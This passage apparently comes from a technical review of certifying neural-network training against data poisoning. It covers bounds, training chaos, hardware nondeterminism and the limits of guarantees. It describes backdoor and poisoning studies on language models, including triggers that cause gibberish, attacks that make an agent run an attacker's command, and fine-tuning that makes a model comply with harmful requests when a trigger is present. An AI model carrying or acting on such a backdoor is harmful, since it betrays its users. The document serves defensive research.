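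But this describes the worst cases and doesn't show that any particular training run is hard. The same paper notes that restrictions on the inputs or on the network's structure can make attacks easy to compute. One experiment by Lorenz and colleagues had roughly 2,000 yes-or-no choices per step, or about 10⁶⁰⁰ combinations, but their solver needed to explore only 116 branches over the first two steps. When the attacker could shift inputs ten times as far, it needed to explore 174,552.

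The exact certification experiments vary in the same way. The solver handled 50 altered labels on the diabetes data but couldn't finish with six flipped labels on the half-moons data, possibly because the diabetes model uses squared error, which requires no yes-or-no variables for the loss.

The hardness results also apply only to exact answers. Intervals quickly give a sound bound for any network, and a certificate is useful if its bound is tight enough. No method can certify behaviour that a real attack can change. Some class of large networks may therefore have useful certificates that are quick to compute, but nobody has found such a class. The programs would also be too large to solve in practice, even if they were not hard in theory.

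### Making networks easier to bound

Optimists can point out that researchers have extended certificates for finished models from tiny networks to medium-sized ones. Lorenz and colleagues expect similar progress for training, for instance from using exact methods only where they help most, or from exploiting sparse networks. Sosnin and colleagues suggest bounding each example's gradient in a separate small problem, so that many machines can share the work.

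Developers can also change the network instead of the bounds. They often include the bounds in a model's training objective so that it learns weights that are easy to certify once training ends. Lorenz and colleagues point out that this is harder when certifying the training process itself, because the excess from one step carries over to the next and later training can't correct it.

Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large parameters let them certify more predictions, because it pulls all the possible models towards the same point. In the ten-label example, if every update also shrinks θ by 20%, its interval never becomes wider than 0.2, even with plain interval arithmetic. But the model then settles at 0.2 instead of the correct 0.6. A deep network might offer a better trade-off, but none of these experiments tests one at scale.

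### Short proofs from an understanding of the model

A more ambitious idea is to replace brute computation with an explanation of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one attention layer and learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, and used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy.

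Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its true accuracy, 99.9% on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses the basic structure of the explanation takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees 95% accuracy. Using more of the explanation reduces this to 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee falls to 70%. A variant that leaves out one refinement takes about as many operations and guarantees only 35%, so a better understanding can make a proof much stronger without more computation.

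These proofs lose accuracy because each part of the model contains small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of unexplained errors as the main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models. Interval bounds widen with depth for the same reason.

Follow-up work has extended the method, but not yet to anything like a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to score explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained non-vacuous proofs for models that learned modular addition and other group operations. That paper explores basing proofs on features that a second network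 extracts automatically, which would reduce the need for human analysis, but it leaves the formal proof to future work. The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automate another step by finding a small part of a network and proving that it agrees with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs.

All of these results concern finished models. A compact proof of average accuracy is also weak evidence against backdoors, because a guarantee of 95% still allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a trigger needs only a few. A proof that covered every input would be much stronger and would make the history of the training data less important. Certifying training in this way would require explaining how the mechanism forms and why a few changed examples can't alter it, which none of these papers does.

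AI systems that write formal proofs might help to find such arguments. They could work in *TorchLean* (2026), a framework in the proof assistant Lean for defining networks, including their attention layers, running them and proving statements about them. It is meant to close the gap between the network a proof describes and the one the computer runs. *FullCert* has such a gap because its software does not account for rounding errors. Lorenz and colleagues think these errors are negligible for their small networks, but a run of millions of steps would need a stricter treatment.

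Better proof-writing would not by itself make certificates easy to compute. In a compact proof, the general argument is short, and almost all the length comes from the calculation on the model's weights, so an AI prover would have to find an argument that needs much less calculation. For training, the calculation would presumably have to process all the data at least once, which is feasible because training already does that. But no known argument gets a useful bound from so little calculation.

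## How sensitive training itself is to small changes

Certification can fail because the bound is loose, so that the enclosure Θ contains many models that no tampering could produce. Tighter bounds solve this problem, but certification can still fail if a small change to the data really can lead to a very different model, which makes the reachable set itself large.

In the ten-label example, the box was too loose because it grew while the real differences between runs shrank. The loss in that example is convex, so with a small enough learning rate, a gradient step on the same data never moves two runs further apart. Neural networks have nonconvex losses with many valleys, so real differences between runs can grow.

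### A loss with two valleys

Training can be sensitive to small changes even with a single parameter, as an example in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) shows. The loss is w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a local maximum between them at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (1 − w²).

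Suppose training starts at w = 0.001, and the attacker can push w by up to 0.002 in either direction, but only once. In the clean run, w first moves to 0.0011 and then climbs towards 1. If the attacker pushes it down by the full 0.002 in the first step, w moves to −0.0009, and within 100 steps it is within 0.01 of −1. Near the ridge, the gap between the two runs grows by about 10% a step. The box in the ten-label example grew just as fast, but here the runs themselves move apart, so no better bound can remove the growth.

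The effect of the push depends heavily on its timing. If the attacker waits until w is close to 1, the same push moves w by 0.002, and the difference then shrinks by about 20% with each step.

### The butterfly-effect experiments

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether real networks behave like this. Most of their experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The procedure was as follows:

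1. Train a network up to some step.
2. Copy it, and slightly perturb the weights of the copy.
3. Train both to the end on the same batches, with the same random choices and deterministic computation.
4. Measure how far apart they are.

Without the perturbation, training produced two identical networks. Any difference that appears with the perturbation therefore comes from how training responds to it, not from noise.

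Some perturbations were random noise. Others were the gradient of an extra batch of training data, scaled to a chosen size, which amounts to inserting one more training step. The researchers compared the finished networks in four ways:

- the distance between their weights
- the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other (no barrier suggests that both networks lie in the same valley)
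- the barrier after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other as well as possible
- the difference between their internal representations of the same images

At the start of training, a perturbation 0.01% as large as the initial weights reliably produced a high barrier, as did changing a single weight by much less than the noise from ordinary hardware. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better way of matching the neurons might change that conclusion.

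The sensitivity falls quickly during training. Perturbations of the same size had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through (about step 125 of 25,000). Halfway through, only the largest ones, at 10% of the initial scale, produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early instability. The paper contradicts itself on batch size, since larger batches improve stability according to the main text but raise the barriers according to the appendix. This contradiction matters for certification because larger batches are one of the few reliable ways to tighten the bounds.

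Neither the weight distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, although a simple linear analysis would allow it. Perturbations of different sizes also gave nearly indistinguishable growth curves. For certification, this means the true reachable set may not grow as dramatically over a long run as the box does, but cutting the attacker's budget may not shrink it much.

### Chaotic and stable phases

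Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with perturbations of 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, another image classifier, perturbing the weights before about step 2,500 led to high barriers and to disagreements on test images, while later perturbations had far less effect. In ResNet-20, the effect dropped somewhere between steps 100 and 500. In both networks, the drop roughly coincided with a turn in the direction of training, which the researchers conjecture marks the end of a chaotic phase.

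Physicists measure chaos with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of the distance between two nearby paths grows. A positive exponent means the distance grows exponentially. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) estimated the exponent for an 83-parameter network that classifies iris flowers. At a learning rate of 0.01, the study found no exponential growth, but the runs still drifted slowly apart, even when they started only 10⁻¹⁴ apart. At a learning rate of 1, the exponent was about 0.33, so the distance grew by about 39% per step.

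For a network of about 50,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits, Jiménez-González and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.68 at a learning rate of 10, which means the distance nearly doubled at every step for about 30 steps. The network learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, which is also where almost every starting point began to show this growth. If that holds more widely, developers have a reason to choose settings that make real differences grow. But these learning rates are unusually high, and each step used the full training set. The same group's *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) recovers the exponent after compressing each snapshot of the network to a single number, which makes the measurement easier to handle but doesn't turn it into a bound.

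Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks tolerate perturbations orders of magnitude larger than freshly initialised ones do, which is one reason to consider certifying only the fine-tuning stage. More pretraining doesn't always make a network more stable, though. When they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from three points in its pretraining, the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pretraining also made OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle.

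The closest evidence on language-model pretraining comes from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a model of 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000 they changed the weights of a copy by one part in 100,000, then continued training both models on the same batches. After 200 steps, the models' most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases and their benchmark answers differed in 16.2%, though their average loss was nearly the same. On one set of 200 questions, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%.

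The stable phase came late in these runs. Across three random seeds, the most sensitive of the tested checkpoints were between steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the least sensitive were at step 4,000 or 5,000. Much of this may reflect the learning rate, which falls towards the end of a run. The learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the two copies' updates diverged, compared with 0.64 for the researchers' sensitivity score.

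In a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, only about 2.3% of top predictions changed. Larger models may be more stable, but this experiment continued training an existing model on different data with a different recipe, so size may not be the reason.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the Adam optimiser's running averages had about as much effect as changing the weights, so a sound enclosure has to bound two additional numbers for every parameter. Damping the updates at sensitive points cut the disagreement from 35.7% to 0.83%, while the final loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03. A developer may therefore be able to gain some stability, at least against random perturbations, by accepting a higher loss.

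### From random changes to chosen data

None of these experiments measures the reachable set. They perturb weights, mostly at random, while an attacker can choose data to move the weights in the most damaging direction, which a random test will probably miss. Liu and colleagues say that computing the worst-case growth rate exactly is infeasible for a language model. But an attacker can only move the weights in ways that some permitted dataset produces, and a small budget may leave few of those.

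Early in training from scratch, this restriction probably gives little protection. One altered example changes the gradients of many weights at once, and a tiny change to one weight is enough to send a small image classifier into another valley. The reachable set in parameters is therefore probably large even for k = 1, at least for networks like these.

A large reachable set may contain nothing harmful. The perturbed ResNets mostly ended up about as accurate as the originals, at 88% to 90%. Because training is chaotic, an attacker can easily change the outcome but would struggle to control it, and measuring how much control attackers have requires experiments with actual attacks. A certificate, however, must hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could retrain the model with many different alterations and keep whichever one produces the wanted answer. If a given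 prediction flips in a third of perturbed runs, a few attempts would be enough, so no certificate could truthfully guarantee that prediction.

The random seed can affect training as much as the data does. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their seed, and two of them diverged. Training on clean data did not diverge with any of the 20 seeds tried. A certificate may therefore be possible for one seed and impossible for another.

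### Far apart in weights, alike in behaviour

The distance between two models' weights can greatly overstate how differently the models behave. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can return its input, x. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second does the same with −x, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. The input weights are 1 and −1, and so are the output weights. Swapping the two neurons reverses the sign of all four weights but leaves the function unchanged.

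A box that contains both versions must let every weight range from −1 to 1. At the centre of the box, every weight is zero and the network outputs 0 for any input. For an input of 1, the models in the box give outputs anywhere from −2 to 2, so the box can't be used to certify even the sign of the output, although the two real models agree on every input. The neurons in a layer of 50, like the one in the electricity model, can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

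Loss barriers are direct evidence of the same problem in trained networks. Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes all contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. If there is a loss barrier between the clean run and a poisoned one, any such enclosure that contains both, however tight, also contains models with higher loss than either.

Two copies of a model can also end up far apart in weight space with no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a larger ResNet on CIFAR-10 after pretraining it on a related dataset, and perturbed one of two copies near the start of fine-tuning. The copies ended about 39 units apart when the perturbation was 0.001% of the initial scale, and about 40 apart when it was a thousand times larger. The barrier was zero in both cases. In the fine-tuned BERT models, weight distance and barrier had little or no correlation.

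It may therefore be possible to certify a model's behaviour even when its parameters can't be certified. As Liu and colleagues point out, the top answer can't change as long as every answer's score moves by less than half of the top answer's lead. If the lead is 6, each score can move by almost 3. The predictions that flipped in their experiments were mostly ones where the top answer had only a small lead, so answers with a large lead might be certifiable even in a run where a third of all predictions can change.

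Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, provide some support for this. They compared language models that differed only in their random seed, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models' predictions grew apart between about training steps 256 and 2,000, then slowly became more alike again, faster in the larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. By the end, predictions of common words agreed well, but predictions of rare words differed more than they had before training. Similarity between such models is therefore a poor basis for ruling out backdoors, because an attacker can choose a rare trigger.

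The natural way to exploit all this would be to track the range of the model's outputs during training, and ignore the parameters. The difficulty is that the current outputs don't determine the next ones. For very small steps, Zhou and colleagues write the rate of change as

change in outputs = −H(θ) × gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs,

where the table H(θ) records how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. H depends on the parameters. If a model computes a × b × x, then a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 give the same outputs for every x, but H is proportional to a² + b², so it is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The same batch moves the second model's outputs about twice as far.

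In the limit of extremely wide networks, H stays fixed, and an equation can describe how the outputs change without tracking the parameters. In ordinary networks, H changes during training. Zhou and colleagues found that it changes a great deal early on and keeps changing afterwards, though within a narrow range of directions. A sound method would need a proven limit on how much H changes, and the obvious way to get one is to bound the parameters again. Nobody yet has a sound method that tracks behaviour directly through ordinary deep training.

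### Rounding, parallel hardware and faults

On real hardware, training on the same data often produces different parameters, although certificates treat training as a fixed function. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in standard double precision if the computer works from left to right and rounds down.

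Graphics processors divide long sums among many units that work in parallel. In the fastest mode, they add up the partial results in whatever order the units finish, as *DASH* (2026) explains for the attention layers of language models. The last digits of the total can then differ from run to run. Results can also change with how a developer divides the work among processors. *CertiSum* (2026) measures how a language model's outputs and training loss change when training splits the model across four processors instead of two.

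These differences are tiny, but Kwok and colleagues changed the outcome of training with even smaller ones. Two runs on the same untampered data can therefore end in different valleys of the loss landscape. If clean runs can produce different models, it is unclear which model's prediction a prediction certified as stable should match.

Developers can avoid this by fixing the order of every sum. *DASH* describes such deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 models deterministic. Fixing the order can noticeably slow computation. One set of fixed-order routines, written for running finished models, slows matrix multiplication by about 20%.

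A training run that repeats exactly on one type of processor can still produce a different result on another, so exact repeatability on one type isn't enough for an outside auditor. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a pretraining run whose computations give the same bits on several types of processor, so anyone can recheck any step on ordinary hardware.

A proof about exact numbers doesn't describe a real training run, even a perfectly repeatable one, because computers round. The bounds have to allow for rounding errors, which compound just as the attacker's changes do. In the ten-label example with no attacker, if rounding adds 10⁻⁷ to the width of the box at each step, roughly the precision of standard 32-bit numbers, the box is wider than 1 after 145 steps. Verifiers of finished networks have a milder version of this problem, since they analyse a single calculation instead of a long chain of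 updates. *No Soundness in the Real World* identifies the order of operations and the number of digits as the two main floating-point issues for these verifiers.

A faulty chip can also return an incorrect result without any error signal, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared healthy and faulty machines on the same training task and found that the loss stayed similar while the parameters drifted towards different optima. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

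In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious updates and recompute the latest step when they find one. This worked well on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it targets errors that look harmful, and a proof has to account for every error. If a run is reproducible bit for bit, an auditor could catch them all by recomputing every step on sound hardware, but this would take about as much computation as training the model again.

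## What successful poisoning attacks already rule out

Successful poisoning attacks show what someone can achieve by choosing the training data, which can't be learned from training's sensitivity to random weight changes. These attacks also limit what a certificate can prove, whatever method the auditor uses.

### Attacks as counterexamples

Suppose planting k documents in a training set makes the finished model answer some prompt differently than it would have after clean training. Then no sound method can certify that k planted documents cannot change the answer to that prompt, even with tighter bounds or faster computers. The same holds for any larger number of documents, because an attacker who may plant more can still plant only k.

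Each prompt has a threshold, the smallest number of poisoned documents that can change the model's answer. If a certificate rules out any attack using up to 40 documents and the best known attack uses 250, the threshold lies between 41 and 250. Better proofs or better attacks can narrow this range.

A successful poisoning attack rules out a guarantee only for the training procedure it was tested on, and a developer who trains differently may face a different threshold. The result also depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. An attack that inserts arbitrary documents doesn't disprove a certificate that covers only small changes to existing documents.

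### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this threshold for language models. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

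The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection.

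Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests, plus poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

For ordinary pretraining, the certifiable budget on triggered prompts is therefore below 250 documents, and a developer can't raise it by collecting more text. This is firmly established only up to 260 billion tokens, while frontier models train on trillions. The models in *Gaperon* (2025), which have up to 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Their developers planted 25,600 harmless samples for each of two triggers that switch the output language, and each sample appeared only once. In the 8- and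 24-billion-parameter models, the triggers worked at least 98% of the time. Trillions of clean tokens therefore don't prevent 25,600 samples from implanting a trigger, but this test doesn't show whether a few hundred would be enough.

Abstract Gradient Training reaches the ceiling much sooner, because its budget applies to each batch separately. If replacing one training example in each of 250 batches changes an answer, the method can't certify that answer against even one planted document, though one document alone might be harmless. Spreading poisoned examples across more batches also seems to help real attackers. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because a model learns the behaviour through repeated updates.

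### Whether the behaviour survives later training

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. A certificate for the finished assistant covers both stages, so it could offer a stronger guarantee than one for the pretrained model alone if post-training removes the planted behaviour.

Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a poisoning attack. They taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In a separate test, their pretraining attacks stopped working after post-training.

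Other attacks do survive clean post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining data to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the most effective trigger worked on 13% of prompts in a model of 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

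Smaller doses had much less effect. In a single 4-billion-parameter run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts and in only 0.07% of all attempts. With 250 documents, it did not issue the command in any of five runs. The known attacks therefore leave open whether a certificate for a finished agent could cover a few hundred poisoned documents. Even at 2,500, a certificate for the model's most likely answer might be possible, because the agent so rarely issued the command.

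It is hard to predict how this changes with scale. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses public web discussions to make models favour one entity over another. However, the larger models in that study retained less of the effect after instruction tuning. A 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of it, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained under 15%.

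### Failed attacks and ordinary prompts

The failure with 100 documents shows that one attack failed, not that a model is safe from 100 documents. The design of an attack matters a great deal. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the planted documents, using the same trigger and share of tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter model, one worked on 93% of prompts and the other on 3%. Anyone who had tried only the weaker design would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

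The poisoned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent, so these attacks don't rule out a guarantee for ordinary prompts that holds against more than 250 poisoned documents. However, an attacker can choose a trigger that occurs in ordinary prompts. The most effective trigger in the agent experiments was a type of file path that a user might mention in a normal request, and paths of that type that weren't in the poisoned documents worked just as well.

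A certificate for a prompt therefore has to exclude attacks that use the prompt's own words as the trigger. This is probably easier for common questions, where the clean data contains many examples that counteract the poisoned ones. The web-discussion attack gives some idea of how a small amount of poison affects answers to such questions. With 0.001% of tokens poisoned, the smallest model preferred the promoted entity 58.3% of the time, up from 55.3%. A shift that small probably leaves most answers unchanged.

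### Average loss is a different quantity

An auditor could instead certify a model's average performance, as in the household electricity experiments. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that if the loss is smooth and training reaches its minimum, the deterioration in performance on clean text is generally proportional to ε², where ε is the poisoned share of the data.

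The ten-label example shows why. The clean labels average 0.6, so the best θ is 0.6. If the attacker replaces a randomly chosen share ε of the labels with 0s, the best θ falls by 0.6ε on average. At that θ, the loss on the clean labels is higher by ½ × (0.6ε)² = 0.18ε². Because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, poisoning a tenth as many labels raises the loss by only a hundredth as much.

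In Halder and colleagues' language-model runs, the deterioration instead followed a power law, ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. To explain this, they solved a regression model in which a few examples have extremely large values and a cap limits how much any one example counts. Raising the cap preserves more information from these rare examples but also gives the poison more influence, so the best cap depends on ε.

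Suppose the chance that a value exceeds t falls as t^(−q). The exponent a is then

- q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples
- 2 − 2/q if examples are far more plentiful than parameters

With q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The researchers hypothesize that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cap in a language model.

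These formulas can't predict whether a backdoor works, because clean test text rarely contains the trigger. In the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 planted documents, ε was about 0.0000016. Even with an exponent of 0.5, ε^a is only about 0.0013, so average performance would hardly change. Yet the trigger made the model output gibberish. The poisoned agents also scored about as well as the clean one on general benchmarks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. A certified limit on average loss may therefore be possible at far larger budgets, but it would not exclude a backdoor.

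### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data makes a poisoning attack work instead of weakening it. They told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German.

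The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts. Training for the same length of time on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

The likely reason is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can link the German influence to either one. It links it mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean examples contain the same task without the influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model. If the clean examples match the task exactly, the strength of the backdoor is

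L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. The term c/n_p doesn't depend on the clean data, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, this was about 500.

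The language models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning. Still, the result means that auditors can't assume a certificate for one dataset still holds after the developer adds more clean data, and they can't establish that a batch of data is harmless by training a model on that batch alone.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these ceilings concern particular training procedures. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit for every possible procedure. Suppose even the best learner needs at least n clean examples to reliably predict the right answer for a given input. The conjecture is that an attacker who can add and remove examples in a training set of size N needs only about N/n changes, up to a constant factor, to reduce any learner to guessing on that input.

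The simplest case is pure memorisation. Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can know a label only by having seen it. It needs about 10,000 random examples to have a good chance of seeing a given input. A training set of one million contains about 100 copies of each input, and an attacker who relabels all the copies of one input controls the learner's answer to it. This matches N/n = 1,000,000/10,000 = 100.

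Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this case, for a task of matching groups of inputs to labels, and for classes that form round clouds of points. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted it in general. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to cause errors everywhere, because one set of planted examples may not be able to affect many different inputs at once. This objection matters less for backdoors, which target chosen inputs.

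Later theorems support a similar trade-off. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training set. If some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. Learning generally takes more examples when d is larger, so an attacker again needs less poison to cause the same error on a harder task. But this limit applies to the hardest data for a given set of rules and averages the error over test inputs, while the conjecture covers each input separately.

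Real data is usually too noisy for a perfect fit. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that the unavoidable extra error is then about √(dη). With d = 1 and η = 1%, this is 10%, compared with 1% when a perfect fit is possible, ignoring constants. Only randomised learners can guarantee this rate. The learner in the proof uses a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome. Certificates usually assume that the attacker sees the learner's random choices, and the guarantee can hold even then.

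Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and the best learner needs a million of them to answer a certain prompt reliably. Under the conjecture, the best possible training procedure could tolerate at most about 1,000 planted documents on that prompt, and doubling the corpus would double that limit. In the experiments, ordinary pretraining tolerated fewer than 250 on triggered prompts, even as the corpus grew. This is consistent with the conjecture, because ordinary pretraining may be far from the best procedure. If the conjecture is true, training many models on separate data and taking a vote would come within a constant factor of the limit, provided the learner needs as few examples as possible. A developer who wanted to certify triggered prompts against thousands of planted documents would have to change the training procedure, because ordinary pretraining does not withstand that many.

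## Certifying only the fine-tuning stage

A developer could certify only the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The auditor would treat the pretrained model as a known starting point and assume that an attacker can tamper only with the fine-tuning data.

### Why fine-tuning looks easier

Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than pretraining, and the developer can choose to train only a small part of the network. Pretrained networks also tend to be less sensitive to small changes than freshly initialised ones. The data is easier to oversee too. Hu and colleagues describe pretraining text as vast and uncurated, but post-training data as usually private and safe. However, a certificate adds little when nobody could have tampered with the data, and is more useful when the data comes from outsiders, such as users who rate a chatbot's answers.

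Freezing every layer except the last simplifies certification the most. The frozen layers turn each input into a fixed list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer multiplies these by its weights to produce scores. If the attacker can change only labels, the features are known exactly, so no uncertainty builds up in the frozen layers. With the usual loss functions, the training problem is also convex.

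If the loss includes a penalty on large weights, the auditor can even ignore the individual training steps. Suppose the loss is an average over n examples plus (λ/2) × (length of the weight vector)², and no example's gradient is longer than G. Replacing k examples changes the average gradient at the old optimum by at most 2kG/n. Because of the penalty, the gradient's length is at least λ times the distance to the new optimum. Therefore

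distance between the old and new optimum ≤ 2kG/(λn).

For example, a yes-or-no classifier might have 100,000 training examples, features of length at most 1, and λ = 0.01. With the standard logistic loss, G is at most 1. If the attacker replaces 100 examples with anything, the weights move by at most 2 × 100/(0.01 × 100,000) = 0.2. So no input's score can move by more than 0.2, and the auditor can certify every answer whose score is more than 0.2 from the decision threshold. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training steps or the size of the frozen network, but it holds only if training reaches the optimum.

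### Retinal scans and steering angles

Sosnin and colleagues applied Abstract Gradient Training to the fine-tuning of two image models. The first was a small network for classifying retinal scans as normal or abnormal. It had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and a dense layer of 100 neurons. The researchers pretrained it on data that excluded drusen, the rarest kind of abnormality, using a method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They then froze the convolutional layers and fine-tuned the network on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed drusen, and the researchers assumed an attacker could have tampered with those scans.

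Once the certified accuracy falls below the pretrained model's accuracy, the developer can no longer be sure that fine-tuning on this data is better than leaving the model alone. If the attacker could only change labels, this happened at about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans if new data makes up half of each batch. An appendix gives the share of new data as 30%, which would make those 600 scans a third of the drusen scans. If the attacker could only alter the images, about 500 scans per batch were enough, with each pixel changed by 0.02. The guarantees were weaker against an attacker who could change both labels and images without limit.

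The certificate for backdoors was much weaker. Certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel of a test image by 0.009, even with no poisoned training data. The main weakness here was the finished model's sensitivity to altered inputs, which a better bound on training would not fix.

The second model was PilotNet, which predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained it on five driving videos, then fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, assuming that an attacker could alter the recorded angles used as labels. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. The certified limit on the error rose with the number of altered labels, and how fast it rose depended strongly on how far each label could move. In one example, the attacker could alter 300 labels in each batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01. The dataset has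 about 32,000 images, so two passes take only a few steps.

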